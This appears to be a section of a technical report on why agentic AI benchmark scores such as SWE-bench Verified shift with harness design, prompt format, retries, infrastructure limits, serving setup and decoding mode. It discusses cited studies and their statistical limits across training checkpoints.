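Qin, Huang and colleagues keep the agentic test but change how the harness communicates with the model. Their framework, ASAP (Agent Scaffold Adaptation for Pretraining Evaluation), treats an attempt as a document for the base model to continue, with no chat template or system prompt. It patches existing harnesses such as SWE-agent and OpenHands, and leaves the tasks and their environments largely unchanged.

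Each step in the document has a Markdown heading, then the model's reasoning, then a command between XML tags. Generation stops at the closing tag, so the model can't invent the command's output. The harness runs the command, adds the real output between another pair of tags, and starts the next step. An attempt ends when the model submits, reaches 30 steps or gets stuck in a loop.

For each task, ASAP pre-fills the document with the first three steps of an attempt by a post-trained model, and every model under test gets the same three. These steps show the base model what a step looks like, and they may also list the repository's files or open a relevant one. The researchers checked that these prefixes don't contain the solution. They stopped at three steps because some longer prefixes revealed parts of the reference patch.

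ASAP also gives the model one chance to recover from each of two common failures. If the model submits before editing any source file, the harness rejects the submission and adds a hint to edit one first. If the model repeats an action without making progress, the harness blocks the repeat and adds a hint to try a different approach. A second failure of the same kind ends the attempt. The hints never contain a command or an edit.

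The researchers tested the format and the prefix on two base models, using 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks and three attempts per task:

| Format | Prefix steps | Qwen3.5-35B, pass@1 | MiMo-V2.5, pass@1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| JSON | 3 | 4.33% | 14.67% |
| Markdown | 3 | 21.67% | 30.67% |
| XML | 3 | 27.00% | 38.00% |
| Markdown and XML | 3 | 33.00% | 42.00% |
| Markdown and XML | 1 | 27.67% | 32.00% |
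| Markdown and XML | 0 | 24.00% | 28.00% |

Qwen3.5-35B scored 4.33% with JSON, a rigid data format that many tool-calling systems use. It scored 33.00% with Markdown and XML, on the same tasks and with the same weights. Someone who saw only the JSON result might reasonably conclude that the model could barely repair software.

The prefix raised Qwen's score by 9 points and MiMo's by 14. MiMo stayed ahead at every prefix length, as Qin, Huang and colleagues stress, but its lead grew from 4 points to 9, so the prefix affects how large the difference between two models looks. Replacing the prefixes with a new set from another model had a smaller effect, changing pass@1 by 1.00 point for Qwen and 2.33 for MiMo. Changes of that size hardly matter when comparing model families, but they could hide a small gain between neighboring checkpoints or be mistaken for one, so a team should save the prefixes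 along with the rest of its setup.

Six base models scored between 7.12% and 37.70% on the full set of 500 tasks with the adapted SWE-agent harness. Qwen3.5-35B, which is also among the ten base models Yu and colleagues studied, reached 34.23%. Much of base models' apparent inability in an ordinary harness is therefore unfamiliarity with the interface.

### Nine checkpoints from one training run

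ASAP provides the most direct evidence about trend lines. It tested nine checkpoints from five stages of training its own 30-billion-parameter model, with eight attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task.

Stage 1 was general pretraining. Stage 2 used higher-quality text, including questions with answers and examples of following instructions, and gradually reduced the size of the weight updates. Stage 3 added text resembling agent trajectories and raised the training context, the amount of text the model handles at once, from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Stages 4 and 5 continued with trajectories and extended the context to 128,000 and then 256,000 tokens.

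Pass@1 was 10.15% at the end of stage 2, 27.30% after stage 3, 29.95% after stage 4 and 30.65% after stage 5. Most of the rise had happened by two thirds of the way through stage 3, when the score was 22.95%.

The trajectories may not explain the whole jump, because stage 3 also changed the context length. Software repair produces long transcripts, and in ASAP the prefix alone can be up to 64,000 tokens long. The stage 2 checkpoint had trained on sequences of 8,000 tokens, so the researchers had to extend its context with YaRN. Some of its failures may have come from handling long documents poorly. Training one branch from stage 2 on longer documents without trajectories would help separate the two causes.

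Comparing checkpoints within a stage avoids most of this problem, because the training data and context length stay the same. The table shows the change from two thirds of the way through each stage to its end. Changes are in percentage points for ASAP and in points of an average score for the conventional benchmarks, which cover knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and code.

| Stage | ASAP pass@1 | Conventional benchmarks |
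|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | +2.23 | +0.25 |
| 2 | +0.73 | +2.31 |
| 3 | +4.35 | +0.09 |
| 4 | +1.10 | −0.13 |

In stages 1, 3 and 4, the conventional average was nearly flat while the agentic score rose. In stage 2 the conventional benchmarks improved more, as expected, since the data in that stage resembled their questions. Qin, Huang and colleagues conclude that ASAP is substantially more sensitive to continued gains in agentic ability. The 4.35-point gain is the best support for this. The gains of 0.73 and 1.10 points are much less certain, even with eight attempts per task. A test whose scores change more is only more sensitive if the change is also larger relative to that test's random variation.

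### Learning the format can look like learning the task

A rising score under ASAP could still mean only that the model had become better at producing valid steps. The researchers could check whether this was the case in the trajectories, because the model acts in a real environment.

Between the end of stage 1 and the end of stage 2, the share of turns that the harness could parse rose from 88.81% to 99.41%, and the share of tool calls that were valid rose from 79.78% to 97.06%. If a harness ended each attempt at the first invalid call, the improvement in valid calls could raise the success rate on ten-call tasks sevenfold with no improvement in programming, by the same arithmetic as in the earlier 50-step example. ASAP is less strict, and the share of tasks solved rose only modestly during stage 2. At the end of that stage, 36.33% of attempts produced a patch that could be applied to the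 code, and 10.15% solved the task.

Better parsing can't explain much of the jump in Stage 3, because the format was already close to perfect. Instead, the model ran tests more often (in 65.64% of attempts), edited source files more often on its own, and produced an applicable patch in 63.88% of attempts.

The 2.7-fold rise in pass@1 can be roughly split into two factors. The share of attempts with an applicable patch grew by a factor of 1.76, and the share of those patches that solved the task grew from 28% to 43%, a factor of 1.53. In proportional terms, slightly more than half of the improvement came from producing applicable patches more often, and the rest came from those patches being right more often.

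Even the first part isn't purely a matter of skill, because repetitive loops and abnormal endings also became much rarer in stage 3, and a model can learn to avoid those by seeing how agent transcripts normally proceed. To see whether its model has become a better programmer, a team should plot the share of usable patches that pass alongside pass@1, though this share can also rise if the model attempts only the easy tasks.

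### Why the line breaks at post-training

After post-training, a model can use an ordinary harness, and a developer will want to add its score to the same chart. Qin, Huang and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of two models on SWE-bench Verified. Qwen3.5-35B's score rose from 34.23% to 49.40%, and MiMo-V2.5's rose from 37.70% to 74.00%.

The researchers call this comparison descriptive because they tested the base models with ASAP and the post-trained models with the original SWE-agent harness. The prompt format, the three prefix steps and the recovery hints all changed along with the weights. In the notation used earlier, they measured $S(\text{post},\text{SWE-agent}) - S(\text{base},\text{ASAP})$, which is a diagonal of the two-by-two grid and can't separate the effect of training from the effect of the harness.

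Filling in the grid is harder here than for two versions of an ordinary harness. A base model would probably score near zero in the original SWE-agent, and using that score as the baseline would credit post-training with abilities the base model already showed under ASAP. A post-trained model can run under ASAP, but it would be working in an unfamiliar format with three steps already done for it. That run is still useful because it at least holds the harness constant. Without it, the developer should plot the scores from the two harnesses as separate lines.

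Some of the behavioral differences have the same problem. MiMo explicitly submitted its work in 26.81% of attempts before post-training and 89.02% after, but the two harnesses handle submission differently. Empty patches fell from 34.67% to 1.60%. That drop is too large to dismiss as an effect of the harness, but the comparison doesn't show how much of it post-training caused.

The base-model line also may not reliably predict where the post-trained line will start. When ASAP gave four base models the same light fine-tuning, the models kept their order, but two of the four were nearly tied, and ASAP treats the result only as a consistency check. Full post-training recipes differ much more. MiMo and Qwen were 3.5 points apart as base models and almost 25 points apart after their own companies' post-training.

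## How the harness changes the score

Base models need a specially adapted harness, but teams also keep editing harnesses that already work. They rewrite a confusing instruction, add a tool or raise the step limit, usually because the agent was failing for a trivial reason. The edit can change a checkpoint's score even though its weights are the same, and it can help one checkpoint more than another.

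### What an edit to each part can do

The system prompt, the fixed text that tells the model how to work and answer, can affect the score. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine agentic benchmarks and searched the logs for causes of failure. AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, includes an instruction not to guess. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes gave no answer even after finding the right information, because it was unsure whether the information was sufficient. Removing that instruction would probably have raised its accuracy without making it better at research.

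Prompts can also contradict each other. AssistantBench asks for a blank answer when the agent can't find the information, but one harness asked for an answer along with a field set to "false". Some models then submitted their reason for abstaining as the answer, which lowered their accuracy. In another case, Kapoor and colleagues threw out the results from a harness for TAU-bench, a customer service benchmark, after finding real benchmark tasks among the worked examples in its prompt. A team that removes such examples halfway through a training run will see a drop in score that training didn't cause.

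Tool definitions list the actions a model can take and the arguments each one needs. Extra tools let an agent do more, but they also lengthen the prompt and give the agent more ways to choose badly. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang and colleagues cite the web-hosting company Vercel, whose agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100% when engineers cut its tools from 15 to 2. They also cite a gain of about 2 points on SWE-bench Pro from adding a search tool. Both numbers come from companies with products to sell, but it's plausible that either adding or removing tools can help.

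The output parser extracts an action from the model's reply. A strict parser may reject a good command because of a missing quotation mark, while a lenient one accepts it but may occasionally misread a reply and run the wrong command. The required output format also affects the score. Qwen3.5-35B, for example, scored very low with JSON in the ASAP tests.

Retries give the model or a tool another chance after an error. Suppose an attempt takes 30 tool calls, a malformed call ends the attempt, and the model solves half of the attempts that get through all 30. An early checkpoint gets 5% of its calls wrong and a late one gets 0.5% wrong. In this hypothetical case, one retry per call changes the picture completely:

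| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint | Gain from training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Score without retries | 11% | 43% | 32 points |
| Score with one retry | 46% | 50% | 4 points |

Real models tend to repeat their mistakes, so a real retry would help less than this. Still, adding retries partway through a training run can hide most of the later improvement in tool calling. The effect also depends on what the harness retries. Rerunning each wrong attempt once would raise a model's score from 50% to 75%, assuming independent attempts, and the result would no longer be pass@1.

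Context compression shortens the history of a long attempt so that the model can still read it. Zhang and colleagues built three harnesses, and the simplest kept every earlier step, up to about 200,000 tokens. The second had a limit of 32,000 tokens, summarized older steps and used a keyword search to bring back the five most relevant. GPT-5.4 used about half as many tokens with the second harness and solved slightly more tasks. According to the logs, models in the simplest harness often reached a plausible fix but then ran out of steps, lost relevant information in the long history or broke something else. Compression can also lower a score if a summary leaves out a file name or a constraint that the agent needs later.

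The step limit affects checkpoints differently if they take different numbers of steps. Suppose checkpoint A reaches a 50-step limit in 10% of its attempts and checkpoint B in 30%, and 40% of those cut-off attempts would succeed with more steps. Removing the limit would then add 4 percentage points to A's score and 12 to B's. A higher limit can also lower the score, since an agent that already has a correct patch may keep editing and break it.

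The stopping rule determines when an attempt ends and, in many harnesses, what the agent may submit. Zhang and colleagues' second harness rejected empty patches but sometimes accepted a patch that fixed the target test and broke others. Their third harness had the model check its work at every step, monitored for loops and could return to an earlier state. It often caught failed edits and broken tests before submission. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents that checked their answers were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. Agents may check more often on tasks they already understand, so requiring every agent to check might help less than that.

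None of this evidence reliably shows how much each part of the harness affects the score. Zhang and colleagues changed the context, tools, error messages, retries, parser and output checks all at once between their first two harnesses. They recommend switching one layer at a time in future studies. Until someone does that for a particular harness, its developers can only guess how much a given edit changes the score.

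### Gaps between whole harnesses

The evidence on replacing one harness with another is better. Kapoor and colleagues compared specialized harnesses, written for particular benchmarks, with a generalist harness that uses the same general-purpose tools and prompts on every benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 tasks, the specialized harness scored higher in 11 of 12 comparisons that used the same model in both harnesses. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce results from scientific papers, it scored higher in 9 of 12. The second result is weaker evidence, because 12 flips of a fair coin give at least 9 heads about 7% of the time.

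Zhang and colleagues, citing the leaderboard, report very large gaps on SWE-bench Verified Mini. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in the generalist harness, GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini lost nearly 48 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 isn't among the nine models that Kapoor and colleagues list, so its scores probably come from a later entry on the leaderboard's website. The counts of 11 and 9 out of 12 are firmer evidence than the sizes of the gaps.

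The better harness also depended on the model. In Online Mind2Web, a test of using live websites, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better with the BrowserUse harness and OpenAI models with SeeAct.

Starace (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, with predictions registered in advance. GAIA is a set of questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps. Five models attempted 139 questions three times in each of three harnesses. One harness used ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. The third had the model write a complete plan without tools, then carry it out from a fresh prompt.

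The headline gap between the best and worst harness for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions is 28 percentage points, excluding attempts interrupted by a software fault on the provider's side. Counting those attempts as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The difference is large because the fault mostly affected the two structured harnesses. On the easier questions, excluding interrupted attempts instead shrinks Opus's gap from 13 points to 3.

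The tools also differed between harnesses. The two structured harnesses had a web search tool and a text editor, while the ReAct harness had an interactive browser. For Opus and Sonnet on the harder questions, the clearest separation was between ReAct and the other two, so some of the 28 points may come from the tools rather than from planning. Taking the best minus the worst of three noisy scores also exaggerates a gap a little.

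The results went against Starace's prediction that the choice of harness would matter less for stronger models. GPT-5.5 had a gap of only 6 points on the harder questions, but within the Claude family the most capable model gained the most from the structured harnesses on those questions. A team therefore can't assume that its harness will matter less as training improves the model.

Even in this study, the harness changed partway through. Some attempts had outgrown the models' context windows, so Starace began cutting the oldest tool results when a history passed 200,000 tokens. The rule applied only to reruns of failed attempts, not to attempts completed earlier.

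### Whether harnesses agree on which model is better

If a harness added five points to every model's score, the models' ranking would not change. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam et al., 2026) measured how far real harnesses depart from this uniform effect. It used task-level results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which by then covered 54 models (counting different reasoning settings separately) and 13 harnesses.

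Their measure works like agreement between two examiners who mark the same students. It is 1 if two randomly chosen harnesses would rank the models in the same way and 0 if their rankings would be unrelated. With very many tasks, it approaches

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MA}^2},$$

where $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance in ability between models, averaged over harnesses, and $\sigma_{MA}^2$ is the variance due to some models suiting some harnesses better than others. The average advantage of one harness over another doesn't appear in the formula because it doesn't affect the order.

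Agreement ranged from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard (95% interval 0.631 to 0.947). The intervals are wide because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses. The difference between these two benchmarks looks real, but the individual values could easily be far off.

Adding tasks would hardly make the ranking of models more reliable. On Online Mind2Web, Hardy and colleagues estimate its reliability at 0.148 with the present 300 tasks and 0.153 with infinitely many. Extra tasks average out the luck of which tasks are in the test, but they leave the same two harnesses in place. Rankings of fixed model-harness pairs were very reliable, between 0.935 and 0.994. A team that never changes its harness can therefore rank its checkpoints reliably in that harness and still know little about how they would rank in another.

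Some evidence suggests that rankings hold across harnesses. Starace cites a study by Ndzomga of 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations, in which the order of the agents stayed stable even though their absolute scores became harder to predict. Models that differ a lot in ability should keep their order more easily, and Hardy and colleagues point out that a group of closely matched models lowers reliability however good the benchmark is. Neighboring checkpoints are usually very closely matched, so their order may be less stable.

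### Dividing the variation between model and harness

Zhang and colleagues tested three models in their three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs for each combination. The step limit, time limits, containers and grading stayed the same. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved.

| | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
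| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

They divide the variance of such a table into three parts:

$$\text{Var}(B) = \underbrace{\text{Var}_M\big[\mathbb{E}_H B\big]}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}_H\big[\mathbb{E}_M B\big]}_{\text{harness}} + \text{interaction}.$$

The model part is the variance of the three row averages, the harness part is the variance of the column averages, and the interaction is the variance that remains. In this table, the model part is 0.6 squared percentage points, the harness part is 16.7 and the interaction is 1.8. The harness accounts for about 88% of the variation and the model for about 3%.

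Zhang and colleagues report that the average variance across harnesses for one model (18.5) was 7.8 times the average variance across models in one harness (2.4). Both averages include the interaction between model and harness, which is how well each model suited a particular harness. This interaction accounted for about three quarters of the variance between models within a single harness, and the other quarter came from differences between models that held up across all three harnesses.

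Changing the harness reversed the order of two models in six of the nine possible comparisons. Three of those reversals depend on a lead of half a point, which is one solved attempt out of 200. The two runs of each combination of model and harness never differed by more than one point, less than the 2.2 to 6.0 points that Bjarnason and colleagues found. If scores normally vary more than this from run to run, some of the interaction is noise.

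The paper's larger claim is that the harness often matters more than the model on long tasks when the models are comparable. It is a position paper defending that claim, and its experiment was likely to support it. Zhang and colleagues chose three models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6), and designed one harness with almost every aid switched off and another with all of them on. These choices were bound to make the model's effect small and the harness's effect large. They acknowledge that the result depends on which harnesses a study includes, and they don't present 7.8 as a general ratio.

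Some of the other evidence comes from vendors. The SWE-bench Pro figures are from Morph, which sells tools for coding agents, and a 14-point gain on Terminal-Bench is from LangChain, which makes software for building agents. On SWE-bench Verified, Grok 4 scored 58.6% in an outside test and between 72% and 75% with xAI's own harness. Companies are more likely to publish a harness change that worked than one that didn't. Epoch AI, which has less of a stake in the answer, found differences of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

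Hardy and colleagues provide the best check, because their data include weak and strong models. When they pooled all nine benchmarks, they found about a 50% probability that harnesses contributed more than models to overall scores. They found an 84% probability that harnesses differed more than models in which tasks they helped to solve. The claim therefore seems right for closely matched models in very different harnesses, but it is unproven in other cases.

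### How far this applies to checkpoints

Neighboring checkpoints should be at least as closely matched as GLM-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6. The nearest direct evidence comes from *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (Le, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which tested six versions of the small model Qwen3-8B in four harnesses. The versions were the original, a fine-tuned one and four that had also gone through reinforcement learning. On SWE-bench Verified, the best and worst versions differed by 0.91 points when averaged over the harnesses, while the best and worst harnesses differed by 7.13 points when averaged over the versions.

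That comparison overstates the danger in an ordinary training run. Le and colleagues used four unrelated harnesses, while a team that edits its own usually changes one or two parts. Their training also had little effect, and longer training can easily change the score more than a harness edit does. ASAP's model gained about 20 points over its last three training stages. An edit worth 5 points would barely change the conclusion about that whole run, but it would obscure most of the changes between consecutive checkpoints.

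The interaction could be larger or smaller among checkpoints than among models from different companies. Suppose a group of models has an ability variance of 4 and an interaction variance of 1, so agreement between harnesses is 4/5, or 0.8. A group of checkpoints might have an ability variance of only 1. Agreement would then fall to 0.5 if the interaction variance stayed at 1, but would still be 0.8 if it shrank to 0.25 because the checkpoints behave similarly.

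It seems reasonable to assume that checkpoints a few hundred steps apart in pretraining share habits. That assumption is poor when the training between them teaches the model to call tools or work for longer, because harness edits affect the score through those skills.

### When training teaches the model a harness

During reinforcement learning, an agent practices in a particular harness. It is rewarded for repairing software, but to do that it must use the harness's tools, read its error messages and submit in its format. Some of what it learns will work in any harness, but the rest may be useful only in that one, so later checkpoints can improve more there than elsewhere. The advice about mini-SWE-agent, not to overfit to one elaborate scaffold, is presumably meant to prevent this.

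To study training across several harnesses, Le and colleagues collected 5,543 attempts by Qwen3-8B at 183 programming tasks, using Aider, OpenHands, Qwen Code and SWE-agent. They first fine-tuned the model on successful attempts, then used the fixed collection for reinforcement learning. They did not train on a fifth harness, a minimal ReAct loop.

The researchers compared two ways of rating an attempt. The "Within" method compares it with other attempts at the same task in the same harness, while "Cross" compares it with attempts at that task in all four harnesses. If every attempt succeeds in OpenHands and every attempt fails in Aider, the model learns nothing from the rewards under Within, because no attempt did better than the others in its harness. Cross reinforces everything the model did in OpenHands, including habits that may be useful only there.

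The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved, with two attempts per task in the training harnesses and eight in the held-out one.

| Harness | Fine-tuned model | After RL, Within | After RL, Cross |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Aider | 1.97 | 1.66 | 2.70 |
| OpenHands | 8.53 | 10.24 | 10.34 |
| Qwen Code | 7.44 | 6.94 | 7.44 |
| SWE-agent | 4.85 | 5.86 | 5.35 |
| Average of the four | 5.70 | 6.18 | 6.46 |
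| Held-out ReAct loop | 4.38 | 4.28 | 4.38 |

Reinforcement learning added about half a point on average with Within and about three quarters of a point with Cross. Both methods gained the most in OpenHands, and neither improved the score in Qwen Code. A team that tested Cross in only one of these harnesses would have seen a gain of 1.8 points in OpenHands or no gain in Qwen Code.

On tasks with a complete set of results, the estimated gains in the held-out harness were −0.03 points for Within and +0.13 for Cross. The test was too imprecise to show whether the improvement transferred. Le and colleagues estimate that it could reliably detect a change of about 0.9 to 1.1 points, which is more than the average gain in the training harnesses. With four attempts per task, the estimate for Cross had been +0.72, almost the same as its average gain in the training harnesses. Even the gain in the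 training harnesses is uncertain, because its interval includes zero after a correction for multiple comparisons.

The agent's behavior depended far more on the harness than on the training. Le and colleagues sorted each step into types such as searching, editing and testing, then measured how much the mix of types differed between harnesses and between models. The difference between the two most similar harnesses was at least 59 times the difference between the fine-tuned model and the Cross model in any one harness.

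The experiment has no model trained in a single harness, so it can't show directly that such training makes a model a specialist. Le and colleagues summarize other studies that come closer:

- Orchard fine-tuned separate models on attempts from mini-SWE-agent and from OpenHands. They solved 53.5% to 57.9% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in the harness they had trained in and 19.0% to 28.0% in the other. This was fine-tuning on examples, without reinforcement learning.
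- OpenForgeRL trained a model in one harness, ZeroClaw, and its score in the unfamiliar Codex harness rose by 4.6 points. When Codex and a third harness were part of the training, the score in Codex rose by 20.3 points. The extra harnesses were present in both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the 20.3 points don't belong to either stage alone.
- Polar trained one small Qwen model separately in four harnesses and tested each result where it had trained. The gains ranged from 0.6 points in Qwen Code to 22.6 in Codex.

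Together these results make specialization to the training harness very likely, although it is still unclear how large the effect is with reinforcement learning alone. Such specialization means that a rising trend line in the training harness reflects both general skill and familiarity with that harness. A team can partly separate the two by also testing a few checkpoints in a harness it never trains in.

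Specialization also makes a harness edit harder to evaluate if the team uses the same harness for training and testing. Suppose the team moves both from v1 to v2 at step 100. The step-100 checkpoint has trained only in v1, so a bridge run may show no benefit from v2, or even a lower score. Over the next few dozen steps, the model adapts to v2 and its score climbs quickly. The climb is real learning, but much of it may only be relearning how to use the tools.

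### Why one constant correction fails

After a harness change, the obvious repair is to test one checkpoint in both versions, calculate the difference and shift the old part of the line by that amount. For checkpoint $c$, the difference is

$$d(c) = S(c,v2) - S(c,v1).$$

The repair works only if $d(c)$ is the same for every checkpoint. If the team measures it at checkpoint $a$ and applies it to checkpoint $b$, the corrected score of $b$ is off by $d(a) - d(b)$. In the invented example, v2 added 8 points to one checkpoint and 10 to the next, so the corrected score would be off by 2 points.

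The errors can be much larger than 2 points. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, moving from the improved harness to the full one added 1.5 points to Kimi K2.6's score, 5 to GPT-5.4's and 9 to GLM-5.1's. If these were three checkpoints and the team had measured the difference only on the one that gained 1.5, the correction would be 7.5 points too small for the one that gained 9. The team would then mistakenly attribute 7.5 points to training when comparing that checkpoint's corrected old score with a later one.

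Adding a constant to correct for the harness fails even on the log-odds scale, $\ln[p/(1-p)]$, which avoids the problem of success rates near 0% or 100%. Moving from the minimal harness to the full one raised the log-odds of success by 0.54 for GLM-5.1 and by 0.35 for the other two models. All three started within 3 points of each other, so their positions on the scale can't explain the unequal gains.

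Sometimes there is no usable difference to measure. Le and colleagues also tested Seed-Coder-8B, a model about the same size as Qwen3-8B. When they moved from the minimal ReAct loop to SWE-agent, Seed-Coder's score fell by 4.40 points, nearly to zero, while Qwen3-8B's fell by 0.07. In OpenHands and in Qwen Code, all 1,000 of Seed-Coder's attempts ended in a harness error. Le and colleagues recorded those scores as unmeasurable instead of zero.

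Even a correction that gets the average score right wouldn't fix the results for individual tasks. In a new harness, a checkpoint can solve ten tasks that it failed in the old one and fail ten that it used to solve, so $d(c)$ is zero even though 20 results have changed. Someone comparing two checkpoints task by task would mistake those 20 changes for an effect of training. A team could avoid all of these errors by measuring the difference at every checkpoint, but then it would already have every checkpoint's score in the new harness and wouldn't need a correction.

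## Drift in machines, model serving, tasks and graders

Scores from different checkpoints can stop being comparable even if the harness code stays the same for the whole training run. The machines may be busier in the third week than in the first, an engineer may have upgraded the serving software, or a website that one task depends on may have shut down. These changes don't appear in the harness's version history, so they are easier to miss than a new prompt or tool.

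### Memory limits and slow machines

Anthropic has made the best measurement of how much machines alone can change an agentic score. Its engineers ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on a cluster managed by Kubernetes, software that runs containers across many computers. Their scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and as many as 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

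The difference came from how the cluster enforced memory limits. Container software has one setting for the memory it reserves in advance and another for the limit at which it kills the container. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount for each task, and Anthropic's cluster used that amount for both settings. As a result, the cluster killed any container that briefly exceeded it, which ended the attempt. The leaderboard's provider lets containers exceed the recommended amount temporarily.

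The engineers then tested six resource configurations with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. Anthropic gives these results for the strictest one, the loosest one and one in between:

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strict limit |
|---|---:|---|
| Recommended amount (strict) | 5.8% | |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No clear change (p = 0.40) |
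| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Up to about three times the recommended amount, extra resources mainly stopped containers from crashing. This barely helped the score, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points but the score rose by almost 4. The drop in errors can explain at most 1.6 points of that rise. The rest must have come from agents doing things that the tighter limits had prevented, such as installing large packages or running memory-intensive test suites.

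A task that involves fitting a Bayesian network shows how this can favor some models. Some begin by installing the usual Python data-science packages, and under a strict limit the container runs out of memory before they write any code. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which needs much less memory.

Training can change how a model approaches a task. For example, ASAP's model ran tests more often after training on agent trajectories. If those tests need a lot of memory, a tight memory limit could start to lower the score even though running tests more often is an improvement.

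The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic used 227 problems with ten attempts each, and the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. It doesn't report a significance test for that gain. Other Claude models showed effects in the same direction but of different sizes, and Anthropic hasn't tested other companies' models rigorously. It recommends being skeptical of leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the setups are documented and matched, and consecutive checkpoints often differ by less than that.

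Server speed can also affect scores. Anthropic's staff noticed, without formally measuring it, that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because busy servers responded more slowly. A slow server lowers the score most directly when attempts have a time limit.

*Learning What to Change* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026), a study of reinforcement learning for a tutoring agent, limits each test attempt to 16,384 generated tokens and 300 seconds. An agent that needs all of those tokens must generate about 55 per second, even if its tools take no time. On a slower server, the attempt runs out of time before the agent can use them all.

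The agent's average response fell from 738 tokens per turn to 308 over the training run, so later checkpoints should finish sooner. A slow server would therefore probably lower the early scores more than the late ones and make the gain from training look larger than it was. Server speed is likely to vary between checkpoints when a team runs its tests on machines shared with other jobs.

### Serving the same weights differently

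Epoch AI lists several reasons the same model can score differently in different deployments, including the inference engine (the program that runs the model), an outdated chat template and the hardware. Even the way a deployment splits the model across GPUs has a small but measurable effect.

Part of this comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A new engine version or a different number of GPUs can change that order. The difference usually doesn't affect the output, but it can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied.

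If this happens once in 100,000 tokens, an attempt of 20,000 tokens has about an 18% chance of containing at least one flip, and everything after the flip can be different. These flips should help about as often as they hurt, so they mostly add random variation rather than shifting the average.

Storing the weights at lower precision is more worrying because it changes them in the same way for every attempt, so any damage shows up in the average. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, retracts an early claim that a 4-bit format was as good as a 16-bit one. The claim came from a run with a single random seed and didn't hold up under a stricter standard. A team that switches to a smaller format to make its tests cheaper should measure the effect on its own checkpoints.

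The software interface can matter even more. According to Epoch AI, the model developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench between its own interface and the standard one for chat models. OpenAI reported up to 3% better results on SWE-bench Verified with its newer interface. Both companies have an interest in people using their interfaces, but the MiniMax gap is large enough to take seriously.

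Changing the chat template carries a similar risk for a team's own checkpoints, because it changes every prompt. *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026), a study of how to choose training problems, uses the same template for training and evaluation. If a team edits the template only for evaluation, it tests the checkpoint on a format the checkpoint wasn't trained on.

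Epoch AI also ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different companies' servers, and every model's score varied between servers. Some servers returned rate-limit errors or incomplete responses, and some had lower token limits than advertised. One never received the reasoning-effort setting, so performance was the same at low, medium and high effort. Epoch AI counted errors as failed answers in this experiment, which it doesn't normally do, so the differences are probably larger than in its published evaluations.

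The servers were noticeably worse at running newer models, and Epoch AI notes that such bugs tend to get fixed over time. A lab training a new architecture could have the same problem in-house. If its engineers fix the serving software during the training run, scores will rise partly because of those fixes.

### Decoding mode can reverse a result

In greedy decoding, the serving software always picks the most likely next token. In sampling, it picks at random according to the probabilities, and the temperature setting controls how often it picks less likely tokens. Some models have a thinking mode, in which they write out their reasoning before they answer.

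Verma tested a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on AIME-24, a mathematics competition, before and after reinforcement learning.

| | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain greedy decoding | 10.0% | 26.7% | +16.7 points |
| Thinking mode | 45.8% | 22.2% | −23.6 points |

Verma first recorded the greedy result as a clear success. But the same training had made the model much worse in thinking mode, which is how people are meant to use it. Switching to thinking mode raised the original model's score by 35.8 points and lowered the trained model's score by 4.5. In the invented harness example, the corresponding gains differed by only 2 points.

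The thinking result is more reliable because it averages four seeds. The greedy gain is only five questions on a 30-question test, and Verma thinks it mostly reflects how the grader extracted answers. This wasn't an agentic test, so it doesn't show how often agents' results reverse. But a team that switched modes partway through a run could draw the wrong conclusion about its training.

In other cases, changing the decoding method shifts the scores but not how much they improve over training. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) tested five checkpoints on 200 school mathematics problems with both methods. Greedy decoding scored about 3 points higher on average, but the score rose by 3.3 points over training under either method.

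Even there, switching from sampling to greedy decoding between the first and last checkpoints would have inflated the measured gain to about 6 points, and the opposite switch would have nearly erased it. The gain without a switch is only six or seven questions, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of decoding than about how much the model improved.

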